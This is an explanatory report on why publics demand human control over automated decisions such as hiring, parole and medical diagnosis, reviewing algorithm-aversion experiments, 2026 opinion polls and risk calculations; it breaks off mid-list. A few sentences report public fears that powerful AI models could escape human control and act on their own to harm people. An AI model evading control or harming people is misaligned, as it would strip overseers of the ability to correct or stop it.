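# When publics demand human control over automated decisions, and whether the demand tracks actual risk

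## What it means to demand human control

Human control over an automated decision means that a person can make, approve or change the decision, review it on appeal, or stop the system that produces it. Such decisions include medical diagnoses, the screening of job applicants, loans and parole. In this field, an algorithm is any mechanical procedure that turns data into a forecast or a decision, whether a tally on paper or a modern AI model. Surveys find that large majorities want people to keep some power over such procedures, and experiments show that some people prefer a human even after learning that the algorithm does better. Officials who write rules for automated decisions have to judge how far this demand reflects a real danger and what else may explain it.

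One experiment shows the demand in a simple form. In November 2020 Filiz, Judek and colleagues, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offers a service, such as reading MRI scans, and to choose whether a computer program or human experts would do the work. The students learned that the program succeeds 70 times in 100 and the experts 60 times. A success paid €4, and a playing card decided the outcome at those odds, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents on average. Of the 143 students, 56 (39%) chose the experts anyway, although all had passed test questions on the rules.

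These students gave up a little money to have a human do the work, although they had no control themselves whether a human or an algorithm did it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) likewise argues that a wish to run one's own life can explain why people trust their own judgement over an algorithm's, but not why they prefer a stranger's.

### The forms of human control

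"A human should be in control" can mean several things. Job applicant screening is a convenient example because it can involve all of them.

| What a person may ask for | What the human does | In the screening of job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A human who decides | Makes the decision, with or without a program's advice | A recruiter reads the applications and picks whom to interview |
| A human who approves | Confirms each output before it takes effect | No rejection goes out until a recruiter has signed it |
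| A human who can override | Replaces an output with a different decision | Rejections go out automatically, but a recruiter can reverse one |
| A human review afterwards | Looks at the case again on request | A rejected applicant asks a recruiter to reread the application |
| A human to talk to | Listens and explains | An applicant can telephone somebody about the decision |
| The power to stop the system | Suspends it or shuts it down | The employer switches the program off for all applicants |

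If the human does nothing, a decision that requires approval waits, while one that is only subject to override stands. A human to talk to is a borderline case. Someone who can only listen has no power over the decision, so strictly speaking this is not a form of control, but people may still want it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Robert Folger in which having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome.

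The share of people who demand human control depends heavily on which forms of control the question offers. In the summer of 2023, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*) asked 1,488 Swiss adults for the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. Averaged over the seven, 7% of answers let an AI system decide by itself, 26% let it decide provided that a human always checks and intervenes if necessary, 41% wanted a human to decide with AI advice, and 26% wanted no AI involvement. These figures support both the claim that 92% demand human control and the claim that only about a quarter want AI excluded. The option in which a human always checks combines approval and override, so the survey cannot separate those two. In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence,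 but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between 45% and 54% want no AI at all in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure, and that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision.

People who are given one form of human control still want others. Wang and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Job seekers were 29 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a human decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. A human re-review after rejection added 16 points, and the option of a human evaluation from the start added 13. Applicants valued the re-review no less when a human already made the decision.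 The choices were hypothetical, the participants came from an online panel, and nobody told them that an appeal takes time and effort, so the exact effects may not carry over to real applications.

The power to stop a system differs from the other forms of control because it can apply to AI as a whole, not just to a single decision. Eight in ten US adults want their government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that these respondents called it "extremely" or "very" important, and connects the result with a growing worry that powerful models could escape human control and hurt people. Respondents with that worry are probably not thinking about whether a person reads job applications. Specialists call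 control at this level "human-in-command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains as humans determining the high-level functioning of the AI. It differs from "human-in-the-loop", where a person keeps the main authority over each decision, and from "human-on-the-loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Official guidance also uses all three terms, for instance on the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026).

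How a government can answer depends on which kind of control people want. Evidence that a program beats experts 70 to 60 is relevant to somebody who wants the experts to decide, but hardly to somebody who wants to be sure that a person could switch the program off, since even a very accurate system may still need a switch. People can also want the switch without wanting to use it. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop.

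### From Meehl's comparison to "algorithm aversion"

The students who turned down the better program showed what researchers call algorithm aversion. The research behind this idea began long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed studies comparing two ways of making a forecast about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the case and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, somebody puts facts about the case into a formula or table and reads off the result.

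One of the studies concerned parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of crime, and simply counted how many were favorable to success on parole. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of the result. Predictions of success based on the count were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set aside some cases as doubtful, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner.

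Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on the selection criteria, and in all but one the statistical forecasts were about as good as the clinician's or better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) concluded that a statistical flaw had made the clinicians in the one exception look better than they were, and that it should have counted as a tie. By then they had 136 studies. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64.

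Later writers often shorten this to "algorithms beat experts", which is somewhat stronger than what Meehl wrote. He pointed out that nearly all his studies predicted success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from psychosis, and he declined to generalise further. Grove and Meehl count ties in accuracy in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. A public that would rather deal with a person could count them in favour of the human, since it could pay for human judgment without reducing accuracy.

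Professionals kept using their own judgement regardless. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this resistance its name and proposed that it arises because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

### The strict and the loose sense

In its strict sense, algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm that one knows performs better. Filiz and colleagues require this knowledge, so someone who doesn't know which option is better cannot show algorithm aversion. In its loose sense, the term means any dislike of algorithms. The loose sense is now the usual one in research, according to *algorithm aversion*, an encyclopedia entry by bidt, a Bavarian research institute. The entry quotes a definition that begins "biased evaluation of an algorithm". The word "biased" is a problem because it implies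 that the dislike is a mistake, even though the definition no longer requires anyone to show that the algorithm is better.

Suppose a tax agency uses a program to choose which returns to audit, and 60% of taxpayers tell a pollster they want human officers to choose instead. Those taxpayers are all averse to algorithms in the loose sense. The poll alone does not show whether the agency needs an information campaign, though an official might conclude from it that the agency does.

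- The agency has tested both methods, the program catches more evasion while troubling fewer honest people, and the taxpayers know this. They are averse in the strict sense, and giving way to them means more evasion and more needless audits.
- Nobody has compared the program with the officers. The taxpayers may be right or wrong, and the sensible response is a trial.
- The program is worse, or it is unfair. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on US tax audits that found racial discrimination by an algorithm. Here the objectors have a point, and a campaign to talk them out of it would protect a bad system.

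Sunstein and Gaffe sort the cases in the same way. In their view, preferring a human to an algorithm looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm performs better. It may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which performs better, and it does not seem to be one when people do.

Even strict aversion is not always an error, though Filiz and colleagues treat every decision to choose the expert as an anomaly because it lowers the student's expected payment. Sunstein and Gaffe allow that people can benefit from making a choice themselves, whatever the result, as a traveller may enjoy planning a trip that an app would plan better. The disagreement is about whether the measured outcome (money, in the experiment) is all that the person has reason to care about. That seems a fair assumption for a bet on playing cards, but it needs justification for parole or medical treatment.

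### Actual risk, the human baseline and tracking

To say whether a demand for human control is well placed, one needs a measure of what the control would prevent. The actual risk of a way of deciding is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all harms:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of a harm and s its severity. Both are estimates, and an honest figure comes with its uncertainty.

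Risk depends on how bad each error is as well as how often errors occur. Suppose a program reading scans misses 3 cancers per 1,000 patients and sends 50 healthy people for a needless biopsy, while doctors miss 4 and send 20. The doctors make fewer errors, 24 against 53. But if a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the program's risk per patient is lower, at 0.003 × 100 + 0.050 × 1 = 0.35 against 0.42 for the doctors. If a missed cancer is only 20 times as bad, the doctors' risk is lower, at 0.10 against 0.11. Two people can therefore agree on every error rate and still disagree about who should read the scans. The same difficulty arises with Burgess's parole figures, because the psychiatrists were better at one kind of forecast and much worse at the other.

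The doctors' figures in this example are the human baseline, which is the error or harm rate of the people who would decide if the machine did not. A machine's error rate means little without it. Filiz and colleagues told their students the baseline, but outside a laboratory somebody has to measure it, and it is easy to make an unfair comparison. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the two methods judged different people, since one might have had the easier cases, and comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to answer. The baseline also has to describe the people who would do the work. Meehl considered the argument that the formula should be compared only with the best clinician, and thought that even this standard would probably not change the overall results much.

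In a third arrangement, a human checks the machine. If doctors who review the program's readings miss 2 cancers and send 45 people for needless biopsies, the risk at the 100-to-1 weighting falls from 0.35 to 0.245. Having the doctors read the scans instead of the program would raise it to 0.42. Putting a human in charge can therefore lower or raise the risk for the same patients, depending on whether the human checks the program or replaces it. Real checks may do worse than this invented one. In one study in Meehl's book, counsellors who knew a formula's forecast of a student's grades tended to be slightly less accurate than the formula, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

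The demand for human control *tracks* actual risk if it is stronger where human control reduces that risk more. Neither high stakes nor the machine's error rate is enough to judge this. The human may be the more dangerous choice where the stakes are highest. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejects from 10% to 30%, the value that job seekers placed on a human re-review changed by no more than three percentage points. An appeal should be worth more when there are more mistakes to correct, so the job seekers may have ignored risk, but they never learned how often a re-review corrects a mistake, and some may have doubted that it would. The result counts against the idea that people want appeals only to fix errors, but it does not establish how much good the appeals would have done.

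### Two questions for a policymaker

A government that faces such a demand needs to know what motivates it and whether it is stronger where human control does more good. Answering one question does not answer the other. A patient may want a doctor only because she wants to be treated with respect, and the doctor may happen to be safer than the program. Another patient may reason carefully from the program's known errors and still be wrong to prefer a doctor, because doctors make more errors. A government therefore needs risk estimates to judge whether a demand is misplaced, and research into motives to learn what people would accept instead of the human they asked for.

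The first step is to measure which form of control people want, for which decisions, and how question wording affects their answers. Experiments can then vary one possible cause at a time, such as the stakes, the kind of task, the chance to adjust an output, a visible error, or what the decision means for a person's identity. Researchers have to estimate risk separately, for the machine alone, for humans alone, and for the two together, before they can compare it with the demand for control over each decision. How much weight the demand deserves, including whether to make human oversight a legal duty, depends on that comparison.

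## Measuring what a public is asking for

Officials who want to know what the public is asking for usually start with opinion polls. In 2026 American pollsters asked thousands of people about human control, and large majorities favored it nearly every time. But the questions varied widely, and few mentioned a cost or an error rate.

### The polls of 2026

The broadest question came from AP-NORC, a polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Respondents rated the importance of several goals for the government, including keeping AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Eight in ten called protecting workers extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of human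 control. About half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competition with China. Human control ranked near the top, but respondents could call every goal very important, so their answers do not show what they would give up for it. The answers also do not show which form of control people had in mind.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults about a legal right to deal with a real person. More than 73% wanted that right in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and included the people who view AI most positively, so dislike of AI cannot be the whole explanation. It is less clear what the right would give them, because a benefits office could honor it with a phone line staffed by clerks who can explain decisions but not change them.

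The Rutgers survey distinguished between letting AI make decisions unsupervised and letting it assist. Few respondents would let it decide unsupervised, but 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole. The researchers questioned 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1. They set quotas for age, gender, race and region instead of sampling randomly, then reweighted the answers to match the population. This corrects for those characteristics, but not necessarily for other differences between people who take online surveys and those who don't.

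Unlike these questions, one in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specified how well the AI performs. Between March 19 and 23, interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults and asked them to suppose that an AI tool was proven to be more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% would prefer to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, interpreted this result as a lack of trust. That explains the 14% who chose the human alone better than the 81% who chose both. A patient who believes that two readers catch more cancers than one has a good reason to want both, even if the AI is the better reader. Whether she is right depends on how often the doctor corrects the AI's mistakes and how often he overrules it when it is right, and the interviewers gave no figures for either.

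The 14% is also much lower than the 39% of German students who chose the experts in the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, where a combination was not an option. The two groups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a survey that offers only "human" or "machine" probably overstates how many people want no machine involved.

Questions about weapons produce a similar spread. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. Support for human control is much higher when the question is about the final decision. ITIF (2026), a US think tank on technology policy, reports that 79% want a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Some people evidently accept software that proposes a target as long as a person has to approve it. ITIF also reports that 75% think AI is not yet reliable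 enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. "Not yet" suggests that better performance could change their minds, which is incompatible with wanting a human "always" to decide. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% agreed with both statements, so neither answer is a good guide to whether a more reliable system would satisfy them.

A second poll under the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on September 30 and did include a tradeoff. It found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This is weak evidence of what people would give up for such standards. The question didn't specify how much development would slow, and the slowdown would mainly affect others. In addition, 64% of the adults AP-NORC interviewed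 that month thought AI was developing too fast, so many respondents may have counted the slowdown as a benefit.

The September polls also bear on which humans should have control. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. A promise to keep AI under human control will not reassure people who mainly fear what other people will do with it. The public also has no clear favorite to exercise that control. In ITIF's results, the institution most often trusted with decisions about AI was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22%, and a quarter of respondents were not sure whom to trust.

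Pollsters often ask about comfort instead of control. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) uses a YouGov survey of 2,500 adults conducted from March 16 to 19. Respondents were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading, and less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their money or driving their taxi. This discomfort doesn't necessarily mean they demand human control, since a person can feel uneasy in a driverless taxi without wanting a law against it. The poll also found that people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose its use in military analysis. Those tasks have little in common, so many answers that look like judgments about a particular use may reflect a general attitude towards AI.

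The Swiss survey by Baumann, Urman and colleagues is more informative than most of these polls about the form of human control people want. About a quarter of its answers excluded AI, compared with roughly half in the Rutgers survey. This difference does not establish that Americans are twice as hostile to AI, because the surveys were three years apart and asked about different decisions with different answer options.

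### Is the aversion an artifact?

Experiments on how people respond to AI show much weaker resistance than the polls do. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average effect was a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging the human option would respond more favorably than a random person judging the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

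Responses varied considerably around this average. Robots drew the most negative responses, and AI in transportation and public safety drew more negative responses than AI in business and management. Aversion also declined over time, especially in judgments of competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

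That conclusion is persuasive for shopping, where a customer can try a product and leave if it disappoints, but it is harder to extend to public decisions. A prisoner who distrusts the program that assesses him cannot take his case to another parole board. How favorably people respond to an AI also does not show whether they want a right of appeal or an off switch. Opinion in the polls has moved the other way too. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

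Still, if design matters this much, anyone reading a study of the demand for human control needs to know which design it used.

### Stating a view or making a choice

What people say about AI in polls does not closely match how they use it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic and 20% had used it for medical advice, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about it. Part of this gap is only apparent, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, unlike an applicant rejected by a program. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, also distinguishes using a tool from trusting it fully.

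Attaching money to the choice makes the test stricter. Filiz and colleagues did this, and many of their students still picked the weaker experts. Logg, Minson and Moore also paid for accuracy in an experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), but got a very different result. They asked 403 people to estimate where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers. An exact answer earned a $1 bonus, and a near miss earned less. Before seeing any data, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model.

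So money alone does not determine whether people choose the human or the algorithm. The two experiments also gave participants different information. Filiz and colleagues stated both success rates, while Logg and colleagues gave none and flatteringly described the model as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts. The human alternative differed too. The German students could choose experts, but the alternative to the airline model was another participant.

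### An expert, a stranger or oneself

Logg and colleagues tested one of these comparisons directly. In the airline experiment, half of the participants chose between the model and another participant, and the other half chose between the model and themselves. The model was chosen by 88% of the first group and 66% of the second. The second group was also more confident in their own estimates than the first group was in another participant's, even though nobody had made an estimate yet. Logg and colleagues suspect that earlier studies mistook people's faith in themselves for distrust of algorithms.

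When patients in a hypothetical scenario follow a doctor more readily than a computer, they may be responding to her training rather than to her being human. Logg and colleagues add that there is no clear standard for how much weight one expert's advice deserves, so it is hard to call the preference for the doctor a mistake.

In a poll question, "a human" could mean different people. A respondent who agrees that a human should decide about loans may be thinking of a banker who has known the family for years, while the bank may mean a clerk in another city with ninety seconds per file. A pollster can avoid this misunderstanding by describing who would do the work, including their training and the time available.

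The results also depend on who is asked. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals the same forecasting problems, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals largely ignored advice whatever its label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups were offered the algorithm's advice. The groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), but a ministry that consults only judges about a program for courts may not learn what the public wants.

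### One option at a time or side by side

Most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues measured something subtler than a choice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The researchers calculate how far the person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone looks at a photograph, guesses that the man in it weighs 143 pounds, and is then advised that he weighs 163. If their final answer is 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so their weight on the advice is 45%. Ignoring the advice scores 0%, and adopting it fully scores 100%.

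In the first experiment, 202 people did this task. All received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both were true, because the figure was an average of many people's guesses. The average weight on advice was 45% with the algorithm label and 30% with the human one (d = 0.42). The gap appeared again when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 people predicted how attractive someone would find a possible date (38% against 26%).

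Each of those participants saw only one adviser, and a direct comparison might have brought out a preference for the human. Logg and colleagues therefore repeated the photograph task with 154 people and let some of them choose between the algorithm and another participant. Of the 52 who chose, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm. Participants still preferred the algorithm, but the result does not show whether that preference grew or shrank, because choosing an adviser and shifting an estimate are different measures.

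Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 researchers, many from a scholarly society for the study of judgment, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 14 points more weight than an algorithm's, but people gave it about 12 points less. An official who guesses how the public feels about algorithms could make the same mistake.

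People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms less than they should. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human adviser was one of those 314 people. They gave the algorithm a weight of about a third and the person about a quarter. According to Logg and colleagues, the most accurate weights would have been 100% for the algorithm and 50% for the person.

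Side-by-side presentation also helps pollsters because it makes people rank their priorities. People who rate human control, jobs and growth one at a time can call all three very important, as many did in AP-NORC polling, but a government can rarely maximize all three.

### Judging the advice or having to act on it

Some studies ask people to evaluate advice they will never use, and others ask whether they would follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that separates the two. People who had to accept or reject a recommendation generally preferred a human's, while those who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from an AI just as highly as plans from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference among people who had to decide weakened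 when the decision felt remote from their own lives.

The airline and photograph experiments are compatible with this if people's preference for a human adviser depends on both the decision's personal relevance and the adviser's standing. Participants in those experiments had to act on the advice and still favored the algorithm, but a stranger's weight had almost no bearing on their own lives, and the human adviser was not an expert.

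A health agency that tests an AI adviser by asking people to rate its leaflets could therefore get excellent ratings but find that few patients follow the advice. It is less certain that political polls underestimate the demand for human control in the same way. Like the people rating leaflets, voters who want AI under human control are in a sense bystanders, but they are judging who should have power rather than the quality of a text.

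Job applicants, prisoners and people who claim benefits live with decisions that somebody else makes. Few studies in this area put participants in that position, although public programs affect these people most. The job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues came close, at least in imagination. So did respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll in March, who were asked about working under an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Eighty percent were unwilling and 15% were willing. The interviewers did not mention pay or what the human manager would be like.

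### A short questionnaire

A government can do better than ask whether people want to "keep a human in charge". Suppose a local office uses a computer program to decide who gets help with rent, and surveys 1,600 residents about what role caseworkers should have. The figures here are invented. A real office would have to measure its own before the survey, and tell respondents whether the possible arrangements differ in how often ineligible people get paid.

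| Question | What the answers show |
|---|---|
| 1. Who should decide: the program; the program, with a caseworker who looks again if you ask; the program, with a caseworker who must approve every refusal; a caseworker with the program's advice; or a caseworker with no program? | Which form of control people want before they know any figures |
| 2. If the office refused you, would it be enough to talk to a caseworker who can explain the decision but cannot change it? | Whether they want power over the decision or a hearing |
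| 3. Of every 100 people who qualify, the program wrongly refuses 6. If caseworkers check its refusals, this falls to 3 *(half of respondents read 5 instead)*. Should they check? | Whether demand is stronger where the check prevents more harm |
| 4. The check would make everyone wait one week longer *(half read four weeks)*. Do you still want it? | How quickly support falls as the cost rises |
| 5. Caseworkers who decide without the program wrongly refuse 9 in 100. Would you rather have them or the program decide? If them, would you still say so if they wrongly refused 20? | How many people are averse in the strict sense, and whether worse human performance would change their minds |
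| 6. Who should be able to switch the program off for everybody: the head of the office, an elected official, a court, an independent board, or nobody? | Whether people want a power to stop the system, and whom they trust with it |

Question 1 comes before the error rates because the figures could influence the answer. The office should assign the versions of questions 3 and 4 independently and at random, so it can separate the effect of accuracy from that of delay. It can also ask half the respondents to imagine their own application and the other half a neighbor's, to see how much personal involvement changes the result.

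Suppose 80% of residents say in general terms that a human should stay in charge. If 60% of them then choose a second look on request and only 10% want no program, the office can keep the program and set up an appeal. If most answer no to question 2, a telephone line will not satisfy them.

The answers to question 3 need more careful interpretation. Suppose 70% of one group want the check when it prevents three wrongful refusals in 100, and 68% of another want it when it prevents one. With 800 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a four-point gap, so this two-point gap would not be evidence that demand responds to the benefit. Before concluding that residents do not care about accuracy, the office should find out whether they took in the numbers and believed them. A test question can show whether they took them in, as in the experiment by Filiz and colleagues. Belief is harder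 to check, but the office can at least ask how many wrongful refusals people expect in practice.

Finally, the office can attach money to the choice for some respondents. Each completes a made-up application with a known correct outcome, picks the program or a caseworker to assess it, and receives $5 if the assessment is right. Choosing the caseworker carries a fee, set at random between 10 cents and $1. The share who choose the caseworker at each price gives a rough measure of how much they value a human decision. Losing $5 is far less serious than losing a home, so the office should not read the amounts as what tenants would pay in a real case. But it can see whether people who insisted on a caseworker in question 1 still choose one when they have to pay.

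## Testing whether stakes or the kind of task drives the demand

People may want a human in control because a mistake would do great harm, or because they think the task calls for a person even when a mistake would do little harm. The two explanations are hard to separate, since sentencing a defendant is both graver than picking a recipe and a different kind of work. If stakes drive the demand, a government should expect it wherever a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, whether a machine is reading scans or driving a bus. If the kind of task drives it, people may accept a machine for some grave decisions and reject it for some trivial ones.

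### Six services with the same odds

In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, each of the 143 German students considered one of six services. Driving passengers, reading MRI scans and evaluating criminal case files could end in death or wrongful imprisonment. Matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for cooking boxes and forecasting the weather could lead to a dull date, a bland lunch or getting caught in the rain without a jacket. The odds of success (70% for the program, 60% for the experts) and the pay were the same for all six.

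The researchers predicted that students would choose the program more often for the grave services, reasoning that people think harder about important decisions and would therefore pay attention to the odds. Instead, 35 of 71 students (49.3%) chose the experts in the grave scenarios, compared with 21 of 72 (29.2%) in the trivial ones. If stakes made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 70 such experiments (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people rejected the program, which was the better option, more often when failure would do more damage.

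Before choosing, the students had rated how serious their scenario was, from 0 to 10. The MRI scans averaged 9.4, driving 8.9, the criminal files 8.7, the recipes 7.9, dating 6.3 and the weather 5.5. For each additional point, the share choosing the program was 3.9 percentage points lower, although the data are compatible with anything from 0.5 to 7.3 points. The rating for recipes is oddly high, since few people would think a bad recipe nearly as serious as a mistake in a criminal case. Some students may have rated how serious a failure would be for the business they were pretending to run.

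The main flaw in this experiment is that the six services differ in much more than their stakes. Reading a scan is more complicated and less familiar to most students than forecasting rain, and it raises moral questions. A car crash may also inspire dread, which is distinct from the amount of harm it causes. Because meteorologists have long used computers, students may have believed the 70% figure for the weather program and doubted it for the driverless car.

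Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Students chose the program about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar tasks (p = 0.59), and for tasks that do and don't need human skills such as empathy (p = 0.99). They chose it more often where automation is already common, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The division by stakes gave the clearest difference, and the researchers concluded that stakes mattered most.

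Six services are too few to support that conclusion. Any two of the ten ways of dividing the services treat four of the six identically, so comparing grave with trivial services largely also means comparing new with established technology. With 22 to 25 students per service, a few unusual answers about driverless cars could change both results.

### One decision with two sets of consequences

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues accepted this criticism and varied only the stakes in a later experiment (*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, 2026). In the spring of 2024, they asked 150 students at the same university to imagine being managers at a large company that needs outside advice on a complex decision. The students could follow a respected management consultant, who succeeds in 60 of 100 such cases, or a specialized computer program, which succeeds in 70. A success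 earned the student €1.

Half of the students read that the decision mattered little and would barely affect turnover and profit. The other half read that a failure would severely hurt turnover and profit and could destroy the company. Thirteen of the 75 students in the low-stakes group (17.3%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7%) in the high-stakes group.

Since the odds are known, it is easy to calculate what aversion costs. The expected success rate of each group is the share who chose the consultant multiplied by 60%, plus the share who chose the program multiplied by 70%:

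Low stakes: 0.173 × 60% + 0.827 × 70% = 68.3%

High stakes: 0.307 × 60% + 0.693 × 70% = 66.9%

If everyone had chosen the program, both groups would have had a success rate of 70%. Aversion therefore lowered the success rate by 1.7 percentage points at low stakes and 3.1 at high stakes. These reductions were small because most students chose the program and the consultant's success rate was only ten points lower.

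But the harm also depends on severity. If the ruin of a company is 100 times as bad as a minimal loss, the expected harm from aversion is nearly 180 times as great at high stakes. Most of that increase comes from severity, since the harm would have been 100 times as great even if only 17.3% had chosen the consultant in both groups. A government therefore has reason to worry about aversion in serious decisions, whether or not higher stakes make people more averse.

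In this experiment, demand for human control did not track actual risk. The consultant always raised the chance of failure by ten percentage points, which matters more when failure is worse, so demand would have fallen as the stakes rose if it had tracked risk.

This reading assumes the students believed the odds were the same at both levels. They may have thought that a consultant takes more care when a company's survival is at stake, while a program works the same way every time. A test question checked that they had taken in the program's success rate, but nobody asked whether they believed it. Some may also have thought like managers and expected a failure to be easier to defend if a respected consultant had recommended the decision.

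The evidence that stakes had any effect is also weak. The difference was 13 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.056, which Filiz and colleagues count as significant because they use a threshold of 0.10. With so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 27 points. If four more students in the high-stakes group had picked the program, the difference would have been eight points and the p-value about 0.23.

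The researchers give some weight to the result for the 99 business students, who may be more familiar with this kind of decision. Among them, the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% at low stakes to 36.2% at high stakes (p = 0.008). Among the 51 students from other faculties, it fell from 30% (7 of 23) to 21% (6 of 28). This second group is far too small to show that higher stakes reduce aversion in anyone, but the overall result comes entirely from the business students. The researchers had not hypothesized any difference between faculties.

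Finally, the real stakes were €1 in both groups, so students who imagined a company collapsing had nothing to lose from it. The two experiments together involved fewer than 300 students, all from one university and mostly in their early twenties. The results make it plausible that higher stakes increase the preference for a human expert, but they would be a poor basis for predicting how patients or defendants behave.

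### Evidence against a simple effect of stakes

Other research on stakes is mixed. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann report that consumers seem less willing to rely on algorithms when more is at stake. But Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found no such effect in *To err is human, not algorithmic* (2021). According to Filiz and colleagues, Renier's team gave participants short descriptions of an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying somebody a job or a loan, and varied how serious the consequences were. The severity made no difference to how strongly participants demanded that the algorithm be improved.

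The two results may be compatible, because people can want a better algorithm without wanting a human to replace it. Someone who reads that a program wrongly refused a loan may want the bank to fix the program and keep using it. Participants in this study also didn't know whether the algorithm was better than a human, and no money depended on their answers, so the study could not measure algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

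Research on customer service suggests that the type of harm matters as well as the amount. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 1,191 effect sizes from studies of customers who dealt with a human or with a machine such as a robot or a chatbot. On average, customers saw the machine as less humanlike, less warm and less competent. The researchers then compared tasks with and without three types of risk:

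- A task has functional risk if the result may fall short of what the customer expects, as with financial advice.
- It has psychological risk if it may hurt the customer's comfort or self-esteem, as when a private tutor corrects a student's wrong answers.
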